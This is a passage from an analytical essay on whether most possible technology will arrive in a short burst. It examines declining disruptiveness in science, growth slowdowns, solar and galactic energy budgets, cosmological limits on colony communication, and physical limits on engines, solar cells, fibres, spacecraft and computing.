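In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues traced most of the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are both zero, and the paper scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. The original data contained about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score, which a software fault had hidden from the published histograms. Holst and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents that scored 1 and had no recorded references, and 93 of the papers and 98 of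 the patents did have references. Such errors became rarer over time, which lowered the average score. Without the works scoring 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

*Nature* published a version of this critique on 12 August 2026, with a reply. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics, said in a statement from VUB, his university in Brussels, that correcting the errors removed almost the entire decline but did not show that science was becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, said the decline was still large when his team used the critics' model.

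In a preprint of their defence, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) report that the disruptiveness score still fell by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents after adjusting for works with no recorded references. The drop for papers is about as large as the difference in score between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also found that a fifth of the critics' matched sample was not research. The non-research items included editorials, obituaries and some Dr. Seuss books, which legitimately have no references. Of the 48 sampled papers that also appeared in the database used for the original study, 45 had their references recorded correctly there.

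Both sides seem to be partly right. A fall of 0.082 is statistically clear, but it is less than a quarter of the fall first reported for the physical sciences. The comparison is rough, because the later figure also adjusts for changes in how researchers cite. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) raise a separate problem in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. As more work appears, there is more to cite, which pushes the average score down. According to The Economist, their analysis suggested that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. The 2024 preprint of their paper says that Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, also found disruption increasing in several kinds of patent related to information technology after they corrected for missing citations.

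Park and colleagues count nearly a hundred studies that find a decline. Studies that use the same index can share its faults, so those that analyse language or competition between products instead of citations are more useful as independent evidence. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites five analyses that dispute the decline or its size, and a supporting review that had not yet been peer reviewed.

It is also uncertain how well the index measures progress. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes a study by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who argue that a high score in the social sciences usually reflects relabelled ideas or missing citations. Progress there comes mostly from building on earlier work, which the index counts as the opposite of disruption. Much engineering also progresses this way. Solar panels can get cheaper for decades without making any earlier research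 obsolete, so a falling score would be compatible with the kind of steady progress that the front-loading argument describes.

### Has economic growth peaked?

In a companion essay to *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Magnus Vinding suggests that the fastest growth in history may already be over. The world economy grew by about 6 per cent a year in 1965 and now grows by about 3 per cent, although it has doubled three times since. He argues that earlier in history, three doublings had always brought faster growth, apart from brief fluctuations. He also thinks that computing power grew fastest between about 1990 and 2005. He considers the probability that growth has already peaked too large to ignore, but does not claim that this is the most likely reading.

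Total output grows partly because the population grows. In Huebner's figures, population growth peaked in 1963, close to Vinding's peak for the economy, so part of the economic slowdown since then reflects smaller families. World output also rises when poorer countries adopt technology that richer ones already have. Economic growth could therefore have peaked in the 1960s even if invention did not.

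Growth has tended to speed up over thousands of years. *Melancholy Hues* (Naudé, 2023) describes three economic eras, foraging, farming and industry, each with faster growth than the last. Population grew by about 0.01 per cent a year some 10,000 years ago (doubling in roughly 7,000 years) and by about 1.6 per cent a year over the past seventy years (doubling in roughly 44 years). The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and better technology then feeds more people. The economist Robin Hanson expects another era of much faster growth, though Vinding notes that Hanson also accepts that the economy may be nearing its limits. Naudé expects societal collapse, which would interrupt the expansion that the front-loading argument depends on.

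The same feedback loop can explain the recent slowdown. As Cowen and Southwood describe, families began having fewer children, first in France and later in most of the world, so population stopped rising in step with output. If so, the long acceleration is poor evidence about the future unless something restores the loop. David Roodman's model of long-run growth, built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, predicts much higher growth rates. Vinding points out that growth was almost always near the high end of the model's predictions from 1600 to 1970 and near the low end from 1980 to 2019. Still, those four decades are a small part of the record, and earlier slowdowns did not last.

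### A burst or a plateau

Falling returns to research are consistent with the front-loading argument, but also with technology stalling long before anyone uses the resources of the solar system. Suppose research effort has always grown by 4 per cent a year and continues to do so, which is close to the recent growth in the number of scientists that Cowen and Southwood report. All past research then equals about 25 years of work at today's level, and cumulative effort rises tenfold every 59 years. If industry in space requires three more tenfold rises, it is about 180 years away.

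Now suppose that research stops growing today and stays at its present level. The next tenfold rise would take 225 years, the one after that 2,250 and the third 22,500, so industry in space would be about 25,000 years away. The record up to today would be the same in both cases. The second case is close to the plateau that worries Shulman. The plateau could become permanent if the civilization lost knowledge as fast as it gained it, or stopped funding research that produced so little.

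Huebner's forecast, taken literally, describes such a plateau. Nearly all *economically feasible* technology would exist within decades, but much of what is *physically possible* would never be built because it would not be worth the cost. The strong claim about physically possible progress would therefore be false. His data cannot establish this, since the limit comes from the curve he chose. But evidence of falling returns cannot rule out a plateau either, so people who cite that evidence for front-loading need a separate reason to think that research resources will keep growing.

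Huebner allowed that the slowdown might reflect the limits of the human brain instead of the limits of technology, and he suggested that artificial intelligence or better ways of filtering information could speed up innovation again. Cowen and Southwood partly blame bureaucracy, and Park and colleagues blame narrow reading. If causes like these explain much of the decline, changing how people do research could speed up progress, and past returns would be a poor guide to how much effort the remaining steps will take.

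## How large a share Earth and the solar system could supply

Research can keep growing only if a civilization has the resources to support it, and over very long periods energy is the easiest resource to measure. Premise 2 is that the Earth and the solar system have enough resources for a large share of all possible multiplications of cumulative research effort. Nobody can measure future research, but physicists know the Sun's energy output well, so we can use energy to test the premise roughly.

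### The energy available

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). An exajoule is 10^18 joules and a year has about 32 million seconds, so the world uses energy at an average rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts, or 20 trillion. Much larger sources exist:

| Source | Power in watts | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
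| World energy use today | 2 × 10^13 | |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.74 × 10^17 | 8,700 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.85 × 10^26 | 2.2 billion |
| The stars of our galaxy | about 4 × 10^37 | about 100 billion |
| Other galaxies within reach | 4 × 10^46 or more | billions |

Using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would raise energy use by 3.9 orders of magnitude, and using the Sun's whole output would add another 9.3. Most of the possible growth in energy use within the solar system would therefore come from capturing sunlight in space.

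People could never use all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Clouds, the atmosphere and the angle of the Sun cut the usable amount to about a quarter, and even very good solar cells would lose more than half of that. Shulman estimates that covering most of the planet with such equipment would still raise energy use more than a thousandfold. The introduction to *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours interview, also warns that an economy of machines could release more heat than the Earth radiates into space and make the planet uninhabitable, which would create pressure to move industry elsewhere. These limits matter a great deal to a civilization that stays on Earth but hardly at all to one that uses the Sun's full output, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of it.

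The figures for other stars are rougher. *A Map of the Universe* gives about 200 billion stars for our galaxy and about 2 × 10^21 for the stars our radio signals will ever pass, or as many as in ten billion galaxies like ours. It also estimates that the average star gives off only about a twentieth as much blue light as the Sun. The galaxy's starlight might therefore equal that of ten billion Suns instead of a hundred billion.

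### From energy to research

A larger energy supply can support more researchers, human or computer, but the two need not grow in proportion. According to the Energy Institute, world energy demand grew six-fold over the past 75 years while the world economy grew 14-fold, so output per unit of energy more than doubled. The Institute's review also includes an estimate that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. Eliminating this waste would triple the useful energy from the same supply, a gain of only about half an order of magnitude.

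The proportion of energy that supports research can also change. A civilization could use nearly all of the Sun's output for entertainment, or to keep enormous numbers of people alive, and do little more research than the world does now. Research grows as fast as energy use only if that proportion stays the same and each unit of energy supports the same amount of research.

The connection would be closest if computers did the research. 80,000 Hours describes a future in which the equivalent of billions of scientists run on computer chips in orbit and send their results, such as drug designs, back to Earth. Shulman calculates that 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth would provide about a million watts for every person alive. If each computer used only about 20 watts, as a human brain does, that would be enough to run 50,000 computers per person.

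Better computers could also do far more research with the same energy. In *The future of growth*, Vinding quotes a passage that puts the performance of the best one-kilogram computer physics allows forty orders of magnitude above that of an ordinary computer. Research might therefore grow by many more orders of magnitude than energy does. But some research needs time more than energy. More energy would not shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for ten years.

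### Three measures of share

How much of the future's progress comes in a particular period depends on what one counts. Three measures are useful:

- The **share of effort** is the part of all research work ever done that falls in the period.
- The **share of orders of magnitude** is the part of all future tenfold increases in cumulative research effort that falls in the period.
- The **share of attainable performance** is the part of the possible improvement, from today's level to the physical limit, that people achieve in the period.

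A century's share of all research can be much smaller than its share of the future orders of magnitude of growth in cumulative research. Suppose a civilization has done 10 years' worth of research on lamps, does 90 more in the coming century, and then does 900 more before it stops. The century accounts for 9 per cent of all the research ever done. But cumulative research grows tenfold during the century, from 10 to 100, and tenfold again afterwards, from 100 to 1,000, so the century accounts for half of the future orders of magnitude.

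The century's share of attainable performance also depends on how good the lamps are. If the century's research raises their efficiency from 20 to 40 per cent, and the limit is 100 per cent, it achieves 20 of the 80 percentage points available, or a quarter in absolute terms. Its share is 43 per cent in proportional terms, because it achieves one of the 2.3 doublings needed to reach the limit.

Under Premise 1, equal steps of progress require equal multiplications of effort, which connects progress to the share of orders of magnitude. The share of attainable performance is closest to what people usually mean by "most of all possible technology", but calculating it requires knowing the limit.

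### A century at the Sun's full output

The following calculation is original to this report and uses deliberately simple assumptions. It assumes that all past research equals 50 years of work at today's level and that research rises in proportion to energy. The technological burst is 100 years of research at the Sun's full output, after which research continues at the same level for another 5 billion years. The calculation leaves out research done while the civilization is still expanding and does not estimate how long that expansion would take.

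1. The Sun's output is 1.9 × 10^13 times present energy use, so each year of the burst adds 1.9 × 10^13 present-day years of effort.
2. A hundred such years add 1.9 × 10^15 present-day years.
3. This is 3.8 × 10^13 times the past stock of 50, an increase of 13.6 orders of magnitude.
4. The next 5 billion years add about 10^23 present-day years, which multiplies the total by another 50 million, or 7.7 orders of magnitude.
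5. The burst's share of orders of magnitude is 13.6 divided by 21.3, or about 64 per cent.

The burst's share of effort is 100 years divided by 5 billion years, or about 2 × 10^-8. This one fifty-millionth of the work brings nearly two-thirds of the tenfold increases because the burst begins with a far smaller stock of past research than the later era does. Of the burst's 13.6 orders of magnitude, 13.3 come from the increase in energy and 0.3 comes from 100 years being twice as long as 50.

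Under these assumptions, if research grew in exact proportion to energy, the first day at the Sun's full output would increase cumulative effort by nine orders of magnitude. No civilization could build experiments, wait for their results and act on them that quickly. The proportional model therefore gives roughly an upper estimate for the burst, unless better methods raise the amount of research per watt.

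Estimating what share of attainable performance the burst could achieve requires assuming a limit. Suppose a machine costs $100 today and could, at best, cost 10 cents. If it gets 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative effort, it reaches that limit after 31 doublings. The burst has about 45, so it achieves all of the attainable improvement.

If each doubling cuts the cost by 5 per cent, 45 doublings reduce it only about tenfold, from $100 to $10. In proportional terms, that is a third of the attainable improvement, since the limit of 10 cents is three tenfold reductions below $100. In dollars, it is 90 per cent, because the burst saves $90 of the $99.90 that engineers could ever save. Measured by the number of machines that $100 will buy, it is less than 1 per cent, because the number rises from one to ten and the limit is a thousand. A claim that a period will bring "most"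 of the improvement in this machine is therefore unclear unless it specifies the measure.

### Adding the galaxy and beyond

The solar system is not the end of the available resources. If the civilization later spreads through the galaxy and does research there for about 5 billion years, the later era gains another 11 orders of magnitude. Adding a billion other galaxies brings nine more:

| Resources used after the burst | Later orders of magnitude | Burst's share of orders of magnitude | Burst's share of effort |
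|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun only | 7.7 | 64% | 2 × 10^-8 |
| The whole galaxy | 18.7 | 42% | 2 × 10^-19 |
| A billion other galaxies as well | 27.7 | 33% | 2 × 10^-28 |

With ten billion galaxies instead of one billion, the last share of orders of magnitude would fall only to 32 per cent. If the galaxy's stars gave as much energy as ten billion Suns instead of a hundred billion, the 42 per cent would rise to 43.

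The table treats all research as one shared stock of knowledge, which becomes less realistic as distances grow. A radio message takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Over 5 billion years there would be time for tens of thousands of such messages, so results could eventually reach everyone, but researchers at opposite ends would duplicate each other's work for a very long time. In the extreme case where a hundred billion star systems never communicated, each could build only on its own research and would accumulate no more knowledge than the solar system could alone. The burst's share would then return to about 64 per cent.

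Galaxies that are far enough apart cannot share technology, because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate. Light that leaves here today can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, which astronomers call the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places it at a redshift of about 1.8, where the expansion has stretched the light we now receive to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Space Telescope's deepest images have already crossed it. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the part of the universe that we could still influence the "affectable universe" and distinguishes it from the parts that we can observe now or later.

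A civilization could settle much of the affectable universe and still be unable to hear from its own colonies. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, measures distances on a map that expands with the universe. On this map, light leaving today can travel at most about 16.6 billion light years, however long it travels. Olson treats this distance as a budget that ships and messages use up:

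R/v + n × R = 16.6 billion light years

Here *R* is the distance to a colony, *v* is the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light, and *n* is the number of messages that the colony and the home galaxy can send in turn, starting with the colony. The ship uses R/v of the budget because light could have travelled that far during its journey, and each message uses *R*. Solving for *R* and comparing volumes, Olson finds that the fraction of the final civilization where colonies can send at least *n* such messages is

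1 / (1 + v × n)^3

If the civilization expands at about 26 per cent of the speed of light, it can never send a message home from half of its final volume. At nearly the speed of light, that share rises to seven-eighths. Distance also limits the number of messages exchanged with closer galaxies. Our galaxy could exchange about 2,770 messages with NGC 300, a large galaxy about 6 million light years away, but only about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away. There is no such limit among the nearest galaxies, the Local Group, because gravity holds them together against the expansion of the universe.

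These results raise the burst's share only slightly. Losing seven-eighths of the volume removes only 0.9 of an order of magnitude. The 5-billion-year time limit is stricter. In that time, a ship going out at nearly the speed of light and a message coming back can cover at most 5 billion light years in total, so no result could return from a colony more than 2.5 billion light years away. A sphere of that radius contains only about one three-hundredth of the affectable universe. This removes 2.5 orders of magnitude and raises the burst's share from 33 to about 35 per cent. Slower ships or shorter working times would raise it further, but it would still be only 42 per cent if no other galaxy contributed anything.

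A colony too far away to reply could still use the knowledge its founders brought and any later messages sent from home early enough to reach it. Its own discoveries would add to what its people know, but not to what anyone in our galaxy knows. Olson notes that a superintelligence concerned only with its home galaxy would gain nothing by settling beyond the distance from which a colony can report. The settlers might still have other reasons to continue.

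### Changing the assumptions

Most of the starting figures could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the result much. The main exceptions are how much energy the civilization can use during the burst and how well research scales when many people or computers work at once. For a civilization that never uses other stars, changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Burst's share of orders of magnitude |
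|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Past research equals 500 present-day years instead of 50 | 62% |
| Burst lasts 300 years instead of 100 | 66% |
| Later era lasts 1 billion years instead of 5 billion | 66% |
| Later era lasts a trillion years | 58% |
| Civilization never uses more than 1% of the Sun's output | 60% |
| Burst uses a millionth of the Sun's output, the later era all of it | 36% |
| Research grows as the square root of energy (λ = 0.5) | 47% |
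| Civilization never leaves the Earth, which lasts another billion years | 38% |

The figure of 5 billion years comes from the Sun's remaining time on the main sequence, the long, stable part of a star's life when it fuses hydrogen in its core. Schröder and Smith (2008), in *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited*, give the Sun's present age as 4.58 billion years and its age at the end of this stage as about 10 billion. By then the Sun will be 1.84 times as bright as it is today. Even if the Sun were that bright throughout the later era, and the era lasted 5.4 billion years, the burst's share would fall only from 64 to 63 per cent.

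The Earth has less time. According to *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), the Sun's brightening will end all life on the Earth's surface in about a billion years unless someone reduces the sunlight that reaches it. After the main sequence, the Sun becomes a red giant and then a faint white dwarf. Schröder and Smith calculate that the red giant will briefly shine 2,730 times as brightly as the Sun does now. The calculation above ignores that energy, but the burst would still account for 61 per cent if the later era's total were ten times as large.

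Although confinement to the solar system helps the front-loading argument, confinement to the Earth hurts it, because the burst needs a very large increase in energy to outweigh the long time that follows. Using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth for a century adds only 4.2 orders of magnitude, while continuing for a billion years adds seven more. The burst doesn't need all of the Sun's output, though. If the civilization eventually uses all of it, the burst's share reaches half once it has about a thousandth of that output for a century, which is still some 20 billion times present energy use.

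The parameter λ, which describes how much less each researcher produces when many work in parallel, is more of a problem. With λ at 0.5, the 1.9 × 10^13-fold rise in energy increases research only 4.4-millionfold. The burst then adds 6.9 orders of magnitude instead of 13.6, while the later era still adds 7.7, because λ reduces the gain from working in parallel but not from working for longer. The burst's share falls to about 47 per cent, and it stays above half only if λ is greater than about 0.56. If the civilization goes on to use the whole galaxy, the share with λ at 0.5 is about a third.

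A low λ also makes the model less absurd, because the first day at the Sun's full output would then add 2.4 orders of magnitude instead of nine. That is still a lot for one day, which suggests that λ would have to fall even lower when research expands so suddenly. A gradual expansion would give researchers more time to learn from each other's results. But λ has been measured only in economies that grew by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows what it would be in an economy a trillion times larger.

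Learning rates do not change the burst's share of orders of magnitude, but they determine how much improvement the orders of magnitude bring. Applying each rate to research effort, as in the example of the $100 machine, gives very different results:

| Cost reduction per doubling | Total reduction during the burst | Further reduction in the later solar era |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 10-fold | about 4-fold |
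| 10% | about 120-fold | about 15-fold |
| 20% | about 24,000-fold | about 300-fold |
| 30% | about 10 million-fold | about 9,000-fold |

Our World in Data gives a learning rate of 20 per cent for solar panels. A 24,000-fold reduction would be extraordinary in almost any industry, and most products would reach a physical limit first. A tenfold reduction from a century of research on the scale of the whole Sun would be disappointing and would leave many technologies far from their limits. Both cases have the same 64 per cent share of the orders of magnitude, so a large share does not guarantee a large improvement.

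### When the share amounts to "most"

Even if research is exactly proportional to energy, the burst supplies most of the orders of magnitude only if the civilization never expands far beyond the Sun. If it uses the galaxy, most of them come after the burst. The claim that most technology is developed during the burst therefore also assumes either that technologies reach their physical limits with the effort that the solar system allows, or that the civilization never uses resources beyond it.

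The assumption that a civilization would not expand beyond its solar system would be hard to defend on technical grounds. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilization that already spans the stars could send colonies to the entire reachable universe relatively easily. A civilization that had used the Sun's whole output for a century of research could probably reach other stars too. It might choose to stay at home, or something might stop it, but anyone who relies on either possibility has to explain why the choice or the obstacle would last for billions of years.

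Physical limits are the more promising route, and technology doesn't have to reach all of them during the burst. If technology reached its limits after cumulative effort had risen by 20 orders of magnitude, the burst would supply 13.6 of the 20, or 68 per cent, no matter how many galaxies the civilization settled later. If the limits were at 30 orders of magnitude, the burst would supply 45 per cent. The burst supplies most of the useful orders of magnitude if the limits are below about 27, provided that research grows in proportion to energy.

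### Grilo's objection

Vasco Grilo, who has written on the long-term future and effective altruism, argues for nearly the opposite of the front-loaded view. In a forum post, he says that most technological progress should happen in the long period after someone develops superintelligent AI, because thinking and computation cause progress and nearly all of both will happen then. He says people usually seem to assume that progress will end soon after superintelligent AI is developed, which he finds very unlikely without a specific reason.

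In a later version of his argument about influential times, MacAskill points out that economic growth of even 2 per cent a year cannot last for 10,000 years, because output would reach 10^19 times present world output for every atom in the galaxy. Grilo replies that slow economic growth does not imply slow technological progress. A civilization whose supply of thinking time has stopped growing still has that supply every year, and it can keep finding better ways to use it. Grilo defines "effective" thinking to include its quality and the efficiency of its methods, so a better algorithm counts as more thinking even if it runs on the same computer.

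The calculation above strongly supports his premise about effort. The burst accounts for only one fifty-millionth of the solar system's future research, and a far smaller fraction once research around other stars is included. If each year of work brought the same amount of progress, the burst's share of all progress would be negligible.

But when returns diminish, most of the effort need not produce most of the progress. Under premise 1, a tenfold increase in cumulative effort brings the same progress whether it takes a week or a billion years. Late in the solar era, cumulative effort grows only tenfold between year 500 million and year 5 billion. Those 4.5 billion years contain 90 per cent of all the research ever done near the Sun but less than 5 per cent of the progress. The fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found favours this side of the dispute.

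Grilo could answer that better methods will make later researchers much more productive, but research in the burst improves methods too. If effective research per watt rises as the square root of cumulative effective research, the burst adds about 27 orders of magnitude instead of 13.6, and the later era adds about 15 instead of 7.7, so the burst's share stays close to 64 per cent. Better methods would favour the later era only if they came disproportionately late, for example because some crucial discovery required a billion years of experiments.

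Diminishing returns answer Grilo's objection only if equal percentage improvements count as equal progress, not if progress means the number of discoveries or some other absolute quantity. If φ, the exponent for how existing knowledge affects further discovery, is zero, premise 1 still holds, but knowledge grows in proportion to effort, so only one in 50 million future discoveries comes in the burst. The machine whose cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling is a less extreme example. If its cost had no lower limit, the number of machines that $100 buys would rise 24,000-fold in the burst and another 300-fold later, so about 99.7 per cent of the absolute gain would come after the burst.

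On the proportional measure, Grilo is also right that most progress comes after the burst if the civilization spreads through the galaxy and technology has no limit within reach. In that case, 58 per cent of the orders of magnitude come after the burst, or 67 per cent if the civilization also spreads to a billion other galaxies. Supporters of the front-loaded view could still say that the burst accounts for a large share.

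Grilo accepts that progress will slow towards zero as technology approaches physical limits, so the disagreement depends heavily on how much research it takes to reach them. More might also be possible than known physics implies. In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Vinding thinks that a civilization would probably discover and exhaust any such hidden potential as well, though perhaps later. The delay matters for the front-loading argument because, if exhausting that potential took the resources of a galaxy, much of the progress would come long after the burst.

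## Whether technology has an upper limit

Premise 3 is that most technologies reach their physical limits with no more research than the solar system can support. People who believe in such limits often start with a calculation showing that economic growth must slow sharply within thousands of years. This doesn't imply that technology will be complete by then, let alone within centuries.

### Output per atom

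In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) calculates that 10,000 years of growth at 2 per cent would multiply output by 1.02^10,000, or about 10^86. This gives the figure mentioned earlier, 10^19 times present world output per atom. He credits the argument to Hanson, who in 2009 assumed that output would double every fifteen years, a faster rate. In the passage Vinding quotes, Hanson calculates that output would grow 10^200-fold in 10,000 years, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

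Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, calculates that 2 per cent growth would multiply output by 3 × 10^70 in 8,200 years, while the galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms. MacAskill's figures imply several hundred times fewer atoms than 10^70, but the difference hardly matters, because output growing at 2 per cent increases a thousandfold in only about 350 years. Expanding to other galaxies would not help much, because even at the speed of light, the volume people could reach would grow only with the cube of time, far slower than exponential growth in the long run.

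One objection is that output can grow without using more matter. MacAskill himself notes that the US economy grew by about 50 per cent in twenty years while its energy consumption did not rise. Karnofsky replies in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He supposes, implausibly, that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagines that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a year of such seconds. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year would reach that total in about 9,150 years, and 1,200 years later it would have to be 20 billion times larger still. Karnofsky says this does not prove that such growth is impossible, but he sees no good reason to expect it.

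It is also doubtful that output is comparable over such long periods. MacAskill gives the example of a person who wants dodo meat above everything else and would therefore consider some people in the past far richer than anyone alive now. Still, whatever "output" means in 10,000 years, it is hard to see how it could keep growing at today's rate.

The calculation limits the average rate of growth over a long period, but it doesn't require growth to be fast. Output could grow by the same 3 × 10^70-fold in about 81,000 years at 0.2 per cent a year, or in about 810,000 years at 0.02 per cent. Growing that much in three centuries would take about 72 per cent a year. The argument therefore rules out today's growth rate lasting 10,000 years, but not slow improvement for a very long time afterwards. Karnofsky knows that readers find the timescale remote. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*,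 he explains that he tries to look at growth as an observer billions of years old would. Such an observer would find 8,200 years brief, but it is still far longer than a few centuries.

Output and technology can also grow separately. A civilization that built copies of one factory on a thousand planets would multiply its output without inventing anything. Grilo argued that technology can also keep improving while output stays level. Karnofsky thinks we will probably run out of both resources and new scientific insights, but counting atoms supports only the prediction about resources. To find out how much technology is left, we have to look at what machines do and how well physics allows them to do it.

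### How far particular technologies have to go

When one design reaches its limit, another may go further. An essay on The Roots of Progress describes how any one technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, rapid expansion and then a levelling off. The speed of propeller aircraft levelled off when their blades approached the speed of sound, and jets then flew faster. Only limits that no design can overcome, such as the speed of light, matter for premise 3.

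The distance left varies enormously between fields. These are approximate figures:

| Technology | Good performance now | Physical limit | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large electric motors | 96% efficient | 100% | 1.04-fold |
| The best gas-fired power stations | 64% efficient | 83% with gas at 1,500°C | 1.3-fold |
| Commercial solar panels | 23% efficient | 34% with one material, 87% with an ideal stack | 1.5- to 4-fold |
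| Strong commercial fibres | 7 gigapascals | 130 gigapascals, for flawless graphene | 18-fold |
| Fastest spacecraft | 190 km a second | 300,000 km a second | 1,600-fold |
| Energy for one arithmetic operation on a chip | 10^-12 joules | 3 × 10^-18 joules | several hundred thousand-fold |

The limit for heat engines, which turn heat into motion, is the oldest. If an engine takes in heat at temperature T1 and gives off waste heat at a lower temperature T2, both measured from absolute zero, then

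maximum efficiency = 1 − T2/T1

Gas at 1,500°C is about 1,770 degrees above absolute zero, and the surroundings are about 300 degrees above it, so an engine running between those temperatures can be at most 83 per cent efficient. Most engines in use are much less efficient than the best power stations. *The Limits of Growth* (2020) estimates that heat engines could become two to three times as efficient, and society as a whole two to four times as energy-efficient. At 1 per cent a year, a fourfold improvement would take about 140 years. This fits within the few centuries of the strong claim, although much of the improvement would come from replacing old machines with better ones that already exist.

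A solar cell made of one material can't absorb light below a certain photon energy, and it loses the excess energy of light above that threshold as heat. Stacking several materials reduces both losses. With unlimited layers and concentrated sunlight, the theoretical limit on efficiency is about 87 per cent.

A fibre's strength depends on the bonds between its atoms. Carbon bonds are among the strongest, and researchers have measured a strength of about 130 gigapascals in tiny, nearly perfect sheets of graphene. A cable long enough to be useful would contain flaws, so engineers might never get the full 18-fold improvement.

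Spacecraft could still become much faster, but the energy they need rises steeply near the speed of light. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to 90 per cent of that speed would take at least 190 years of present world energy use, even if no energy were wasted. Going from 90 to 99 per cent would require nearly five times as much energy and would shorten the journey by only 9 per cent, as measured from Earth. The useful limit for travel between cities is much closer to present speeds. A vehicle moving at orbital speed just above the ground would reach the other side of the world in about 42 minutes, compared with about 22 hours for an airliner that could fly there without stopping.

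Computing has the longest way to go. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to

k × T × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. An operation erases information if nobody could work out the inputs from the result. The table assumes that one arithmetic operation includes a thousand such erasures, and it compares that minimum with the A100, the 2020 chip that Shulman used as an example. Newer chips are several times more efficient, which still leaves a factor of about a hundred thousand.

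Landauer's limit doesn't apply to computers that never erase anything, and physicists have found no law against building them. The physicist Seth Lloyd therefore looked for a more basic limit. The figure of forty orders of magnitude above an ordinary computer comes from his calculation of what a one-kilogram computer could do if all its mass went into computing. If computing power doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, computers would reach that limit in about 250 years. Vinding also quotes Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, who calculated that no civilization could keep up this pace for more than 600 years, even if it colonized space at the speed of light. But Lloyd's machine would be a ball of radiation at around a billion degrees, with as much energy as a large hydrogen bomb, and nobody knows how to contain or program one.

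Whether computing supports premise 3 depends on which limit we use and how performance scales with effort. Suppose performance rises in proportion to cumulative effort, which is roughly how the cost of information technology has fallen with production. Reaching Landauer's limit would then take about six orders of magnitude more effort, well within the 13.6 that a century at the Sun's full output would add. Reaching Lloyd's limit would take forty orders of magnitude, so the technological burst would achieve only about a third of the possible improvement, measured in orders of magnitude. If performance instead rises as the fifth power of research, as chip density did in the data of Bloom and colleagues, eight orders of magnitude more research would be enough to reach even Lloyd's limit. Nobody has evidence about which relation would hold that far beyond current technology.

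We also can't infer much about cost from efficiency limits. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says that some of the first commercial solar panels, in the 1950s, cost about $1,800 per watt, compared with about $1 now. Efficiency could not have improved nearly that much, since no panel can exceed 100 per cent. Most of the saving came from cheaper materials and manufacturing, where the limits are harder to calculate. Shulman uses biology as a guide to those limits.

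### What living things show

Shulman compares algae with solar panels by treating an organism's doubling time as its energy payback time. He says cyanobacteria can double in as little as 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days. The solar panels with the lowest energy inputs take about two-thirds of a year to repay their energy, even in an equatorial desert. A panel that matched cyanobacteria would do so nearly 500 times sooner.

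This doesn't mean that one device could combine the best features of both. Algae turn only a few per cent of sunlight into stored energy, so they grow quickly but collect much less energy than a panel of the same area. Shulman also warned on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 that the fastest doubling times require ideal conditions. Cyanobacteria float in water, which makes it hard to give them what they need and to extract anything useful. An industry that had to create ideal conditions would grow more slowly than the organisms.

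Judging by brains, computing could become much cheaper and use much less energy. On Shulman's lowest estimate of what the brain computes, it needs about a seventh as much energy per operation as the A100 chip. On his higher estimate, it is nearly 700 times as efficient as the chip. In his post on Reflective Disequilibrium (2020), he notes that the brains of some small ants make up more than a tenth of their body weight. Based on how efficiently ants turn food into tissue, he thinks an industry could grow brain tissue for a few dollars per kilogram, while an A100 cost between $10,000 and $20,000.

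A kilogram of brain tissue would be a poor substitute for a chip, though. Shulman points out that brains grow with partly random connections, so nobody can copy a file into one, and each has to learn everything from the beginning. The brain proves that cheap, efficient computation is physically possible, but not that a computer can be both as cheap as tissue and as easy to copy as software.

Biology sets a minimum for what is possible, which can be far below the maximum that physical law allows. On the same assumption of a thousand erasures per operation, the brain uses between several hundred and tens of thousands of times the energy that Landauer's limit requires. Evolution also had to work with materials that grow in warm water, without steel or vacuum chambers. Matching biology would therefore improve computing and manufacturing enormously, but would still leave room for improvement in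 both.

### The case for endless progress

People who reject premise 3 can accept every figure in the table. They argue that a list of limits on familiar machines leaves out most of invention.

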